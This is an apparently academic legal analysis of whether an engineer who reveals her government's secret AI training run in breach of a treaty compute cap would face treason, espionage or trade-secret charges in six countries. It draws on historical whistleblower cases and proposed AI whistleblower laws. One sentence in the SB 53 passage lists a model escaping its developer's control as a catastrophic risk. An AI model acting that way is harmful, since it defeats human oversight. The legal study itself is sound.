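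A group of law professors had proposed a more ambitious rule, under which a disclosure would be criminal only if it did more harm than good to the common welfare. This resembled a public-interest defence, which acquits a person whose disclosure benefited the public more than it harmed the state. Arndt and colleagues rejected the proposal because judges would have had to assess the political consequences of a leak, often before anyone could know them. Germany therefore relies mainly on fixed categories. The committee did accept that courts must interpret the offence of revealing state secrets in light of press freedom, as the Federal Constitutional Court had required in a 1966 case about the magazine *Der Spiegel*. But Heinrich thinks that press freedom alone cannot justify publishing a genuine state secret.

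Section 93(2) covers only two narrow categories of violation, and Brockhaus infers from this that other illegal state secrets generally keep their protection. The engineer therefore cannot rely on ratification alone. Her government's secret breach of a ratified trade agreement, for example, could still be a state secret if hiding it were important to Germany's external security.

According to Arndt and colleagues, a departure from the treaty also does not count as illegal for this exception if the treaty partners know of it. They wanted to allow for limits that everyone regards as obsolete but nobody has formally repealed. But if a rival's intelligence service had already found the training run and its government had chosen to say nothing, the engineer might lose the exception even though the public still did not know. Her lawyers could reply that there was no longer any point in hiding the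 run from that rival, but Heinrich notes that a fact can remain secret even if one foreign power knows it. A prosecutor might even have used the rule about partners' knowledge against Ossietzky, because German officials assumed that the Allies knew about most of the rearmament.

Even when the exception applies, a separate provision punishes officials who breach official secrecy and thereby endanger important public interests. Brockhaus discusses applying section 93(2) to this provision by analogy, but the statute's text does not do so. A ministry engineer could therefore be safe from a treason charge and still face prosecution for breaking her duty of confidence.

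### Whether a cap on AI training is an arms limitation

The official English translation of section 93(2) refers to "international arms control agreements", but the German word, *Rüstungsbeschränkungen*, is narrower and means limits on armaments. An agreement to exchange information about missile tests is arms control, but it does not limit weapons. The engineer would have to show that a cap of 10^24 FLOP limits armaments.

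The legislative history helps her somewhat. Arndt and colleagues say that the text refers to any arms limits Germany has accepted by treaty, not only those on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Their example is the treaty on the Western European Union, a former defence alliance through which West Germany had accepted limits on its weapons. The legislature's wording can therefore cover kinds of weapon that nobody had thought of in 1968. MIRI's draft also resembles an arms treaty in its inspections, equipment controls and provision for military action against a violator.

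But the cap applies whatever a model is for, so it would stop a company from training a large translation model as well as an army from training one to plan cyberattacks. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Brockhaus gives as an example of an arms limitation, forbids Germany to acquire nuclear weapons but allows it to run reactors. A limit that doesn't depend on the technology's purpose looks more like a safety rule, and an ordinary safety treaty falls outside section 93(2).

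A court would probably treat a run for the armed forces as a breach of an arms limitation, particularly if the treaty described advanced AI as a military danger. A commercial run would be a harder case. The ban on analogy in German criminal law protects the accused, so judges could extend an exception in her favour, but they might hesitate because the legislature chose its two categories deliberately. She might not need the exception for a purely commercial run, because the offence of revealing a state secret without meaning to harm Germany covers only secrets that an official body has kept or caused others to keep.

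She could also argue that the run violated the free democratic basic order. The Constitutional Court's definition includes the government's accountability and the duty of officials to act within the law, and a ministry that hid an illegal run from the Bundestag would violate both. Brockhaus makes a similar argument about the surveillance that Snowden exposed, but he admits that German courts might not accept it because the concept is so flexible. They would certainly require something worse than ordinary illegality, because otherwise the exception would cover almost any unlawful act by an official and the narrow wording on arms limitations would have little purpose.

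The German constitution requires the Bundestag to approve treaties of this kind by statute. The Bundestag could settle the matter by adding one sentence to that statute declaring that the cap counts as an arms limitation under section 93(2).

### Foreign recipients and honest mistakes

The engineer may publish her evidence, even though a foreign government can then read it, but she loses most of this protection if she gives it only to that government. Under section 97a, anyone who gives an illegal secret to a foreign power or its intermediary, and thereby creates a risk of serious harm to Germany's external security, faces the penalty for treason, which is at least one year in prison, and between five years and life in especially serious cases. Such cases typically include the abuse of a responsible position that carries a special duty to guard secrets, and her job could well be such a position.

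Arndt and colleagues wanted to keep public debate free while punishing secret dealings with a foreign power. Heinrich explains that the law accepts the harm publication may do because public debate can lead the government to correct the violation. A private message to a foreign government does the harm without starting the debate, and it leaves the country's own government believing the matter is still secret. He adds that people who send such messages act like spies, for their own benefit or to damage the state.

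The point about debate is good, but the comparison with spies does not fit the engineer, and section 97a applies whatever her motive. The rule is also odd for a treaty. Germany owes the cap to its treaty partners, and under section 93(2) hiding a breach from them is part of what makes the secret illegal, yet section 97a punishes the person who tells them directly. A defender of the rule could reply that publication also informs the partners, and lets the German government answer in public.

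According to Heinrich, the required harm may come from the illegality itself. If the other parties would respond to the news with sanctions or an attack, prosecutors could count that response as the danger the engineer created. A more serious breach would therefore make the offence easier to prove. If she believed that the treaty entitled her to inform the other parties, Heinrich would treat this as a mistake about the law that she could normally have avoided. The court could, but would not have to, reduce her sentence for it.

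A report to a treaty body would also raise the question of whether the body is a foreign power or an intermediary for one. Heinrich describes intermediaries as people who work for a foreign power, or on its instructions, in a way that means they can be expected to pass the secret on. An inspector on loan from a rival's ministry might fit this description. The Coalition Technical Body in Scher and colleagues' draft would be more likely to fit it, because it must forward every report to Washington and Beijing. The Bundestag could exempt such reports by enacting a reporting clause.

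Section 97b deals with insiders who are wrong about the illegality. Suppose the messages the engineer read were about a different run, and the treaty body had authorised the one she revealed. Her government would then have had a genuine secret. Normally, German law does not treat people as acting intentionally if they misunderstood a fact that forms part of the offence. Under section 97b, however, she is still punishable if she was to blame for the mistake, if she was not trying to prevent the supposed violation, or if her disclosure was not an appropriate way to prevent it.

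Arndt and colleagues expected a person in this position to make inquiries, examine the evidence thoroughly and choose the least dangerous course. Under the statute, a disclosure is usually inappropriate if she has not first asked a member of the Bundestag for help. If she received the secret as an official or soldier, or had formally accepted a duty of secrecy, she must also have gone to a superior, though her superiors are the people hiding the run.

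Even approaching a member of the Bundestag may be unsafe. Arndt and colleagues thought that members were entitled to receive such information, so telling one was not an offence. Heinrich reports that most legal scholars now disagree and regard only the responsible committees as generally entitled to it. On this view, the engineer could commit an offence by taking the step she is expected to take under section 97b.

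Heinrich considers section 97b badly drafted and overly cautious, and thinks it undoes much of the liberal reform in section 93(2). Brockhaus would repeal it. Their criticism is persuasive, because an insider can seldom be certain that a court will agree with her about the treaty. To be safe, she has to follow section 97b even if she is almost sure that the secret is illegal, which in practice means trying the domestic authorities first. The Reichsgericht demanded much the same of Küster and Jacob, but unlike them, she may publish if the authorities do nothing.

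### The United States: supreme law and the Espionage Act

An American engineer would face little risk under the Constitution's narrow Treason Clause. In *Cramer v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that helping an enemy is not treason unless the person intends to betray the country. The main danger is prosecution under the Espionage Act, and the treaty offers little protection against that.

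The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes ratified treaties supreme law, but courts cannot apply all of them. American lawyers call a treaty self-executing if courts can enforce it directly, without an act of Congress. The leading modern case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty ratified by the United States required them to. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must reconsider his case and those of about fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush instructed the state courts to comply.

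The Supreme Court decided six to three that Texas did not have to obey, and Texas executed Medellín that August. The United States had a duty under international law to comply with the ruling, because under the United Nations Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions. But the majority read these words as a promise that the political branches would act, not as an instruction to judges. They also held that the president could not turn such a promise into domestic law on his own.

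The AI cap would probably meet the same difficulty, because it binds governments and the Senate often declares that a treaty it approves is not self-executing. The engineer could then correctly say that her country had breached the treaty, but she could not enforce the cap in court.

Congress could change this through implementing legislation. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to prohibit people in their territory from doing what it forbids states to do, and in 1998 Congress complied by making it a federal crime to possess or use chemical weapons. Prosecutors used the law to charge Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on another woman's property. In *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court found that Congress had not meant the law to reach such a local crime, but nobody doubted that the statute could bind individuals. Under a similar law on AI, the engineer's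 superiors would be committing a crime by carrying out the state's breach.

It would still not make her disclosure lawful. The Espionage Act protects information relating to the national defence and has no exception for information about illegal activity. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read "national defence" broadly. It also noted that the provision at issue covered information that would help a foreign nation, friendly or hostile, even if its release did not injure the United States. News of a secret training run would help every other party to the treaty, because they would learn that the United States had exceeded a limit they were keeping to.

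Good motives are not a defence either. In 1984 Samuel Morison, an analyst in naval intelligence, gave a British defence magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. He said he wanted Americans to understand the Soviet threat. His lawyers argued that Congress had meant the Act for spies, not people who talk to the press, but the Fourth Circuit upheld his conviction in 1988. Prosecutors must show that a defendant acted wilfully, which courts generally take to mean that she knew the disclosure was unlawful, but they do not have to show that she wanted to harm anyone. The engineer's best chance might be to argue that a run by a private company had nothing to do with national defence, which would be difficult if the military had paid for it.

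The rule against classifying information to hide lawbreaking is weaker than it sounds. Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, forbade officials to classify information in order to "conceal violations of law", and earlier presidents had issued similar bans. The words "in order to" limit the ban to officials who meant to conceal a violation. An official could say, perhaps truthfully, that he classified the run to keep its methods from foreign engineers. In a 2012 freedom-of-information case about waterboarding, the Second Circuit refused to order disclosure, rejecting the argument that the interrogation method's illegality required it. A president can also rewrite an executive order without Congress's approval.

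The order does not amend the Espionage Act. If the engineer could prove that her superiors had classified the run only to deceive the inspectors, she would have good evidence that the classification was improper. Prosecutors could reply that the Act protects defence information whether or not it was validly classified. Unless Congress had also changed the Act, she could therefore face prison for revealing a breach of the cap, even though the president and Senate had made the cap supreme law.

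### Britain and Australia: whose interests the state has

In dualist Britain, the government normally has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The Commons can delay ratification by voting against the treaty, but this procedure does not make the treaty domestic law. In a 1989 case about the International Tin Council, the House of Lords confirmed that courts cannot enforce rights under a treaty that Parliament has not enacted. The AI cap would bind the United Kingdom, but it would not bind the engineer's employer until Parliament passed an act.

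The trial of Clive Ponting is the closest British courts have come to considering whether an official can serve the state by acting against its ministers. Ponting, a senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, believed that ministers were misleading Parliament about the sinking of the *General Belgrano*, an Argentine cruiser, during the Falklands War of 1982. In July 1984 he sent two documents about the sinking to Tam Dalyell, a Labour member of Parliament.

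Prosecutors charged Ponting under section 2 of the Official Secrets Act 1911. The section allowed an official to pass information to someone if it was his duty to do so "in the interest of the State". Ponting argued that he had such a duty to Parliament. Mr Justice McCowan told the jury that the duty meant an official duty, and that the interests of the state were the policies of the government then in power. This left Ponting with almost no legal defence, but the jury acquitted him in February 1985.

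McCowan's ruling clearly expresses the view that an official cannot be loyal to the state and disobey its government. That view would apply less clearly to the engineer, because her government would have one public policy, expressed in a treaty it had ratified, and a secret policy of breaking it. A lawyer could argue that the public policy was the official one. But governments can change their policies without announcing it, and a judge who deferred to ministers on defence would probably also defer to them about what their policy was.

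Parliament removed the opportunity to make this argument when it replaced section 2 with the Official Secrets Act 1989, which contains neither the phrase about the interest of the state nor a public-interest defence. David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5 who had given documents to a newspaper, argued that such a defence still existed. The House of Lords rejected this in 2002 and found the Act compatible with the right to free expression, partly because he could have asked for permission to disclose or taken his concerns to certain officials. For most civil servants and government contractors, the prosecution must prove that a disclosure about defence was damaging, but damage includes danger to British interests abroad. Retaliation by the other parties to a treaty could therefore count against the person who exposed the breach, as it can in Germany under section 97a.

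In 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegations before the vote on invading Iraq. Such spying would arguably have broken treaties on diplomatic privileges. When she was prosecuted, she planned to plead necessity, and her lawyers asked for the government's legal advice on the war. In February 2004 the prosecution offered no evidence, so the court acquitted her without deciding whether the illegality of the operation mattered. Defendants can win such cases when a jury sympathises with them or the government does not want a trial, but these acquittals do not give later insiders a right to disclose.

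If the engineer dealt with a foreign power, she could instead be charged under the National Security Act 2023. The Act allows life imprisonment for anyone who discloses protected information for a purpose that they know, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, if the conduct has the required link to a foreign power. A court might again have to decide whether it can be contrary to British interests for a treaty partner to know about a breach that Britain has promised not to commit.

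Australia is dualist too. David McBride, the army lawyer behind the Afghanistan leak, relied on his oath rather than on a treaty. He had sworn to serve the Queen according to law, and his lawyers argued that this gave him a duty to act in the public interest even when orders forbade it. In November 2023 Justice David Mossop of the Supreme Court of the Australian Capital Territory ruled that McBride had no such duty and that a soldier had to obey lawful orders, including orders not to disclose information. McBride then pleaded guilty, and in May 2024 Mossop sentenced him to five years and eight months in prison. The territory's Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal a year later.

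McBride's case is an imperfect guide to the engineer's. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation used his documents to report on alleged unlawful killings by special forces, but he had mainly wanted to show that commanders were investigating soldiers too readily. The killings would have breached the Geneva Conventions, which Australia has ratified and enacted in domestic law. This did not help him, because the court ruled on his own duty, not on whether the documents revealed crimes. An Australian engineer's oath argument could therefore fail even if Parliament had made the training run illegal.

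### Russia and China

Alexander Nikitin's case shows that courts can enforce a rule against keeping certain facts secret. Nikitin, a retired Russian naval captain, helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write a report on radioactive dangers from the Northern Fleet's submarines. The security service arrested him in February 1996, and prosecutors charged him with treason and disclosing state secrets.

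The St Petersburg City Court acquitted him in December 1999. The constitution makes officials liable for hiding facts that endanger life or health, and Russia's law on state secrets does not allow them to classify information about the environment. The judge also objected that the prosecution relied on secret decrees and applied rules retroactively, and he accepted that much of the information came from open sources. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2000. Because the judgment had several grounds, it does not show that a Russian court would acquit a defendant whose only argument was that the information was illegally classified.

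The engineer could make such an argument under Article 7 of the law on state secrets, which bars officials from classifying environmental information and violations of the law by state bodies and their staff. Article 15 of the constitution makes Russia's treaties part of its legal system and generally gives them priority over conflicting statutes. On the plain wording, Russia's breach of a ratified AI treaty is a violation of Russian law that officials may not classify. The Russian rule is broader than the German exception because it is not limited to armaments. It also casts doubt on Jescheck's claim that German law is unique, although he was writing decades before Russia adopted the rule.

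The treason article makes the engineer's position much worse than this suggests. In November 2012 Russia widened it to cover helping an international organisation, and not only a foreign state or foreign organisation, in activities against Russian security. The amendment also dropped the requirement that the activity be hostile and directed against the country's external security. An engineer who reported to a treaty body might therefore commit treason even if Article 7 meant that she had disclosed no secret, because the treason article also covers other forms of assistance. Prosecutors would still have to present an inspection as an activity against Russian security. In 2023 Russia raised the maximum penalty to life imprisonment. Courts hear these cases in secret and very rarely acquit, so Nikitin's success in 1999 is weak evidence about her chances today.

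China's constitution does not settle whether treaties are part of domestic law. Some Chinese statutes give treaties priority on particular subjects. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 commits the state to performing its treaties in good faith, but prohibits treaties from conflicting with the constitution. An engineer would have no clear basis for asking a court to apply a treaty's general cap on training. Chinese rules forbid officials to classify matters that the law requires them to publish, but she could rely on this only if a law required the government to make the training run public. A duty to declare it confidentially to inspectors would not be enough.

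Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully provides state secrets or intelligence to organisations or individuals outside the country. The usual sentence is five to ten years, with life imprisonment for serious cases, and another article allows the death penalty when the harm is especially grave. In 2005 a court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years under Article 111 for sending a foreign website an account of official instructions to newspapers on handling the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The article would cover a Chinese engineer's disclosure whether she made it to a foreign newspaper, a treaty body or a rival government. Because it also covers "intelligence", she could commit the offence by passing on information that officials had never formally classified.

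### The engineer's position in six countries

The table covers a case in which the engineer's state has ratified the cap but has not passed a reporting clause or a law making the run a crime. In this case, the run is a military project that her superiors have classified.

| Country | Is the cap domestic law? | Whom does it bind at home? | Does the breach lose its protection as a secret? | Does she have a defence? |
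|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, through the statute approving the treaty | Mainly the authorities | Yes, if the cap is an arms limitation; telling a foreign power remains a crime | She needs none against a treason charge for publishing an illegal secret; section 97b excuses some honest mistakes |
| United States | Formally yes, but courts probably could not apply it without an act of Congress | The federal government | No; a ban on classifying to hide lawbreaking would not displace the Espionage Act | No public-interest defence |
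| Britain | No | Nobody until Parliament legislates | No | None based on the public interest |
| Australia | No | Nobody until Parliament legislates | No | Her oath would not provide one |
| Russia | Yes | Mainly the authorities | Yes, on the wording of the secrecy law | She could cite Article 7, but the treason article also covers help that involves no secret |
| China | Unclear | At most the authorities | Probably not | None that she could rely on |

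## Whether it matters who is told: overseers, the press, a treaty body or a rival state

The law can treat the same disclosure differently depending on who receives it, as section 97a does in Germany. The four positions on what the engineer has done also differ on recipients. Hardly anyone would call her a traitor for going to an inspector general at home, but even people who admire her might hesitate to defend her if she went straight to the rival's intelligence service. The disputed cases are disclosures to the treaty body and to the press.

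### National overseers

A report to a national overseer is compatible with all four positions. The Reichsgericht expected citizens to take complaints to the domestic authorities, and someone who thinks the engineer is carrying out her country's law would also start there. Someone who thinks she is serving the country against a few dishonest officials could accept such a report too, provided the overseer is independent of those officials. Someone who believes in a duty to humanity has no reason to object if the overseer can stop the run.

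The AI whistleblower laws fit the engineer's case badly, because legislators wrote them for a different problem. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an open letter of June 2024 from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The engineer has nearly the opposite problem, because the run breaks a treaty but may not break any statute, and she may be unable to show that it endangers anyone.

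California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, protects reports of a breach of the act's own transparency rules or of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, according to the text published by FindLaw. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, and exceeding a treaty's cap is not one of them. The act applies only to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, about forty times the size of the engineer's run. It would therefore still cover a company that had trained such a model before the treaty, but not a new laboratory.

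SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. If the run was a federal project and American courts could not apply the treaty directly, the government could argue that the run counted as lawful activity even though it breached the treaty. Only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents may report a catastrophic risk under the act. LawAI thinks this covers most people whose work relates to safety, but it might not cover an engineer who schedules training jobs, and it leaves out contractors.

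She might be better protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency. The California Senate Judiciary Committee says the state's whistleblower hotline takes calls about possible violations of "state or federal statutes, rules, or regulations". That list doesn't include treaties, but it would include an act of Congress implementing one. Even without such an act, a company that hid the run might have made a false public statement about its models' catastrophic risks. SB 53 forbids such statements, so any employee could report one.

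The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Chuck Grassley, would suit her better. It would protect reports of any violation of federal law connected with developing AI. Her lawyers could argue that the run is such a violation because the Constitution makes ratified treaties part of the supreme law. Her employer could answer that a company cannot violate a treaty that addresses only governments. The bill would also protect reports of a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. If other countries might respond to the run with sanctions or an attack, she could say that the run endangers national security. Prosecutors would use the same prospect of retaliation to show that her disclosure did harm.

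Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that it was still pending. He and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. California's law may not last in its present form. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), a bill now in the House would replace state safety laws for the largest AI models with federal rules.

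A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. It also protects reports to EU bodies. A German engineer can therefore report her company's breach of the AI Act to the European Commission's AI Office, and this is ordinary compliance even if a French official reads the report. This shows that states can make reporting across borders routine. But the directive would probably cover an AI treaty only once the EU had written the treaty's limits into one of the listed laws. The AI Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

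### Classified evidence and complicit overseers

These laws mainly restrain employers. They can stop a laboratory from firing the engineer but not prosecutors from charging her, and Grassley's bill protects only a "lawful act". If her superiors have classified the run, she has to take the evidence to someone with the authority to receive it. An American civil servant can take classified information to an inspector general. Intelligence staff and contractors can do the same under a 1998 act, which also gives them a route to the intelligence committees in Congress.

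Officials along that route can obstruct a complaint. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, which should have sent it to Congress within days. The acting director of national intelligence held it back because Justice Department lawyers advised him that it did not concern an intelligence activity. Congress received the complaint only after the dispute became public. A complaint about a secret training run at a defence laboratory could fall outside the act for the same reason.

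An insider who uses the proper channels may still face prosecution. Thomas Drake, an executive at the National Security Agency, complained about a wasteful surveillance programme to an inspector general and to congressional investigators. He was also in contact with a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors later charged him under the Espionage Act, but in 2011 they dropped the serious charges and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The Online Citizen's *The man who told the truth the world already knew*, a sympathetic commentary on Mordechai Vanunu, treats Drake's case as the definitive answer to anyone who tells insiders to work within the system. His contact with the reporter makes it weaker evidence than that.

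Overseers may also respond too slowly. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, note that the EU directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. The engineer's run took two weeks, so an overseer could meet both deadlines and still give feedback long after the laboratory had finished the model.

The four positions diverge if the overseer does nothing or is part of the deception. The Reichsgericht would still have forbidden her to tell anyone abroad, which in practice would leave her silent. Someone who thinks her loyalty belongs to the constitution would send her to the legislature or, if that failed, to the public. Someone who holds the compliance view would send her to the treaty body, but only if the treaty authorises her to report there. Someone who thinks she has a duty to humanity would send her to whoever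 can stop the run, which might be the rival state.

### Article 15 of the torture protocol

One treaty in force protects people who inform an international body about their own state. The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, which the General Assembly adopted in 2002, created a subcommittee that visits prisons and police cells. Article 15 forbids any authority or official to order, apply, permit or tolerate a sanction against a person or organisation for giving the subcommittee "any information, whether true or false".

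Article 15 is broader than the whistleblower clause in Scher and colleagues' draft, which covers only credible information given in good faith. Under that clause, a government could declare the engineer's report false and prosecute her for bad faith. Article 15 prevents this, though it also protects some liars. The phrase "any sanction" would naturally include a criminal conviction. However, the article is addressed to officials, so a dualist state might need legislation before its courts could apply it.

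The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture is an imperfect model for arms control. A guard who reports beatings to its subcommittee gives no advantage to a foreign army. The subcommittee's 25 members are independent experts rather than government delegates, and they keep their reports confidential unless the state agrees to publication or refuses to cooperate. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the protocol, so the states that matter most for an AI treaty have not accepted such protection for informants even in prisons. The subcommittee also has little power to enforce Article 15, which bans reprisals against people who give it information. In October 2017 it suspended a visit to Rwanda, partly because it feared reprisals against people it had interviewed.

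No arms-control treaty in force appears to have an equivalent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview staff at a facility, but representatives of the inspected state have the right to be present. Only a member state can demand a challenge inspection, the kind intended for suspected cheating, so an insider who wrote to the inspectorate would need a government to take up her case. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's "national technical means of verification", mainly satellites, but did not protect informants.

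The UN Security Council went further with Iraq in Resolution 1441 of November 2002, which gave inspectors the right to interview anyone in private and to take people abroad with their families for interviews. In late January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that his team had asked eleven people in Baghdad for interviews, and that none would speak without an Iraqi official present or away from Iraq's monitoring office. They may have had nothing to reveal, but they also had good reason to fear the police despite the resolution.

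### Whether the treaty body is a foreign power

Whether a treaty body counts as a foreign government or foreign power depends on the statute. Congress has sometimes named international organisations separately when it wanted a law to cover them. In 1998, for example, it extended the law against bribing foreign officials to officials of public international organisations. An American court could therefore infer that "foreign government", used alone, does not include a treaty body, especially one that the United States helps to run. Britain's National Security Act defines a foreign power by listing foreign governments, their agencies and governing parties, without mentioning international organisations.

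The engineer might be convicted whatever the treaty body's status. The ordinary disclosure offence in the American Espionage Act covers disclosure to anyone not entitled to receive the information. The British act also applies to a person who intends to benefit a foreign power, whoever receives the report first. Because the Coalition Technical Body would have to forward everything to Washington and Beijing, an American engineer would know that China would read her report.

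But the forwarding rule distinguishes her from a spy, because it would inform her own government at the same time as the rival. Fabre's case against spies and the German defence of section 97a both depend partly on the insider's government not knowing what has leaked, so neither applies fully to a report that reaches both governments. The drawback is that her government would learn almost at once that someone had talked.

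Whatever the law says, the engineer's fellow citizens might still object that the treaty body includes rival states. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. A country that has accepted verification has agreed that its rivals may learn about its breaches, so the engineer does not undermine its declared policy by helping them do so. However, the definition does not establish who may supply the information. Harack and colleagues also conclude that states cannot yet verify limits on computation in data centres, though they might be able to after five years of serious effort. A treaty signed before then would depend heavily on people like the engineer, so its drafters would have a strong reason to expressly authorise them to report breaches.

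The appeal to humanity supports telling a treaty body better than it supports telling any single government, because the body represents a common decision and can send inspectors before anyone retaliates. Scher and colleagues' draft would weaken this advantage by giving the United States and China vetoes over inspections.

### Economic espionage

If the run took place in a private laboratory, her evidence may include trade secrets, which is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to 15 years in prison for taking or passing on a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, its agent, or an entity it controls. The House committee that reported the bill wanted "benefit" to include strategic and reputational gains as well as economic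 ones.

The fact that the run happened might not be a trade secret, but records of how the laboratory trained the model probably would be. Prosecutors have already used the act in an AI case. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for copying files on the company's AI chips and data centres while he was involved with technology businesses in China. The engineer who reported the run would have a very different purpose. But if she knew that her report would benefit a foreign government, prosecutors would not have to prove that she intended it to.

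A 2016 amendment protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not mention foreign or international officials, and it gives immunity only from trade-secret law, so it would not help with classified files. An engineer with unclassified records could hand all of them to an American inspector general, but she would risk an economic-espionage charge if she sent them to the treaty body. She would be safer giving the treaty body's inspectors only the site, the dates and the number of chips, which would probably be enough to start an investigation.

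### The press and the rival government

Exposing a breach is harder to defend as compliance when the report goes to the press. Neither the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention nor Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty protects reports to newspapers. Because the AI draft covers reports to any party to the treaty, it would protect an American who told Beijing but not one who told the *New York Times*. German law has almost the reverse rule, treating disclosure to a foreign government more severely than disclosure to the press.

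Germany's rule fits better with the idea of serving the country against its government. If officials have deceived parliament and the public, going to a newspaper informs the people who can hold them to account, while going to Beijing informs people who have no vote in the country. The usual objection is that foreign governments read newspapers too. A reporter can reduce the harm by leaving out technical details and asking the government for comment before publication, but cannot control how other states react.

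Ganz and Koch advise against protecting disclosures to the public in American AI law. They acknowledge that international best practice protects such disclosures when there is grave danger or when the authorities persistently fail to act, but call this protection unprecedented in the United States. "Unprecedented" is too strong, because in 2015 the Supreme Court held that federal whistleblower law protected Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that his agency was cancelling missions on long flights. He was protected because only a regulation, not a statute, had prohibited the disclosure. The same law excludes information that an executive order requires officials to keep secret, so classification would defeat the engineer's claim.

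Disclosure to a rival government is the hardest to defend. A rival has the strongest reason to investigate an insider's report, but also the strongest reason to exaggerate the breach or keep the information for later use. Harack and colleagues count intelligence operations among the ways states check each other. The scientists who told Britain and the United States about the Soviet biological programme exposed a violation of a ratified treaty, so a report to a rival can serve a treaty's purpose. But Lee's objection applies fully here, because the insider lets another state choose when and how to use the discovery.

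### Vanunu, Mirzayanov and Hussein Kamel

Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona. According to The Online Citizen, he took 57 photographs there and gave them to the *Sunday Times* of London, which spent weeks checking his account. Before the article appeared in October 1986, an Israeli agent lured him to Rome, where others drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years, of which he spent more than eleven in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, the authorities have kept him from leaving the country and restricted his contact with foreign journalists, and they renewed these conditions in July 2024.

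Israel could convict Vanunu of treason without showing that he had dealt with an enemy government, because Israeli law treats delivering information as assistance to an enemy if the person knows it may fall into the enemy's hands. Information published in a newspaper almost certainly will. A country with a law this broad can convict someone of treason for telling the public. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu's case does not show what difference ratification would have made.

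The chemist Vil Mirzayanov had worked for many years at a Moscow institute that developed chemical weapons. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that Russia had produced a powerful new nerve agent while it was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev had announced in 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. The security ministry arrested Mirzayanov that October, and prosecutors charged him with disclosing state secrets, not treason. They did not charge Fyodorov, who had not worked at the institute. After protests from scientists and governments abroad, prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994.

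Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in November 1997. When the article appeared, Russia did not yet have even the limited duties of a signatory, so Mirzayanov could accuse his government of deceit but not of breaching the convention. By the time he went on trial in early 1994, the government had publicly accepted the ban and was prosecuting him for saying that it had worked against the ban. The embarrassment may have helped him, though Russia was also unusually open to foreign pressure in those years.

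Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes and helped to hide them. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 after a quarrel within the ruling family. In Amman he spoke to UN inspectors and to American and British intelligence, so he reported to both an international body and rival governments. In 1991 Iraq had accepted Security Council Resolution 687, which bound it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention.

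Kamel's defection soon prompted Iraq to admit that it had put biological agents into weapons, which it had previously denied, and to lead the inspectors to a large store of documents at a chicken farm. The government claimed that Kamel had hidden them without its knowledge. He returned to Baghdad in February 1996 after receiving a promise of pardon, and within days members of his own clan killed him as a traitor, though no court had charged him.

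A rival government may use only the part of an insider's account that supports a war, even if the account is truthful and complete. Kamel had also told the inspectors that Iraq destroyed its banned weapons in 1991. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney cited Kamel's defection as evidence that inspections could not be trusted to find what Iraq was hiding, but he did not mention that statement.

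The table also includes Carl von Ossietzky and Walter Kreiser, who were journalists rather than insiders, because theirs is the only case here in which people told just the press about a breach of a ratified treaty.

| Person | State's obligation | Recipient | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
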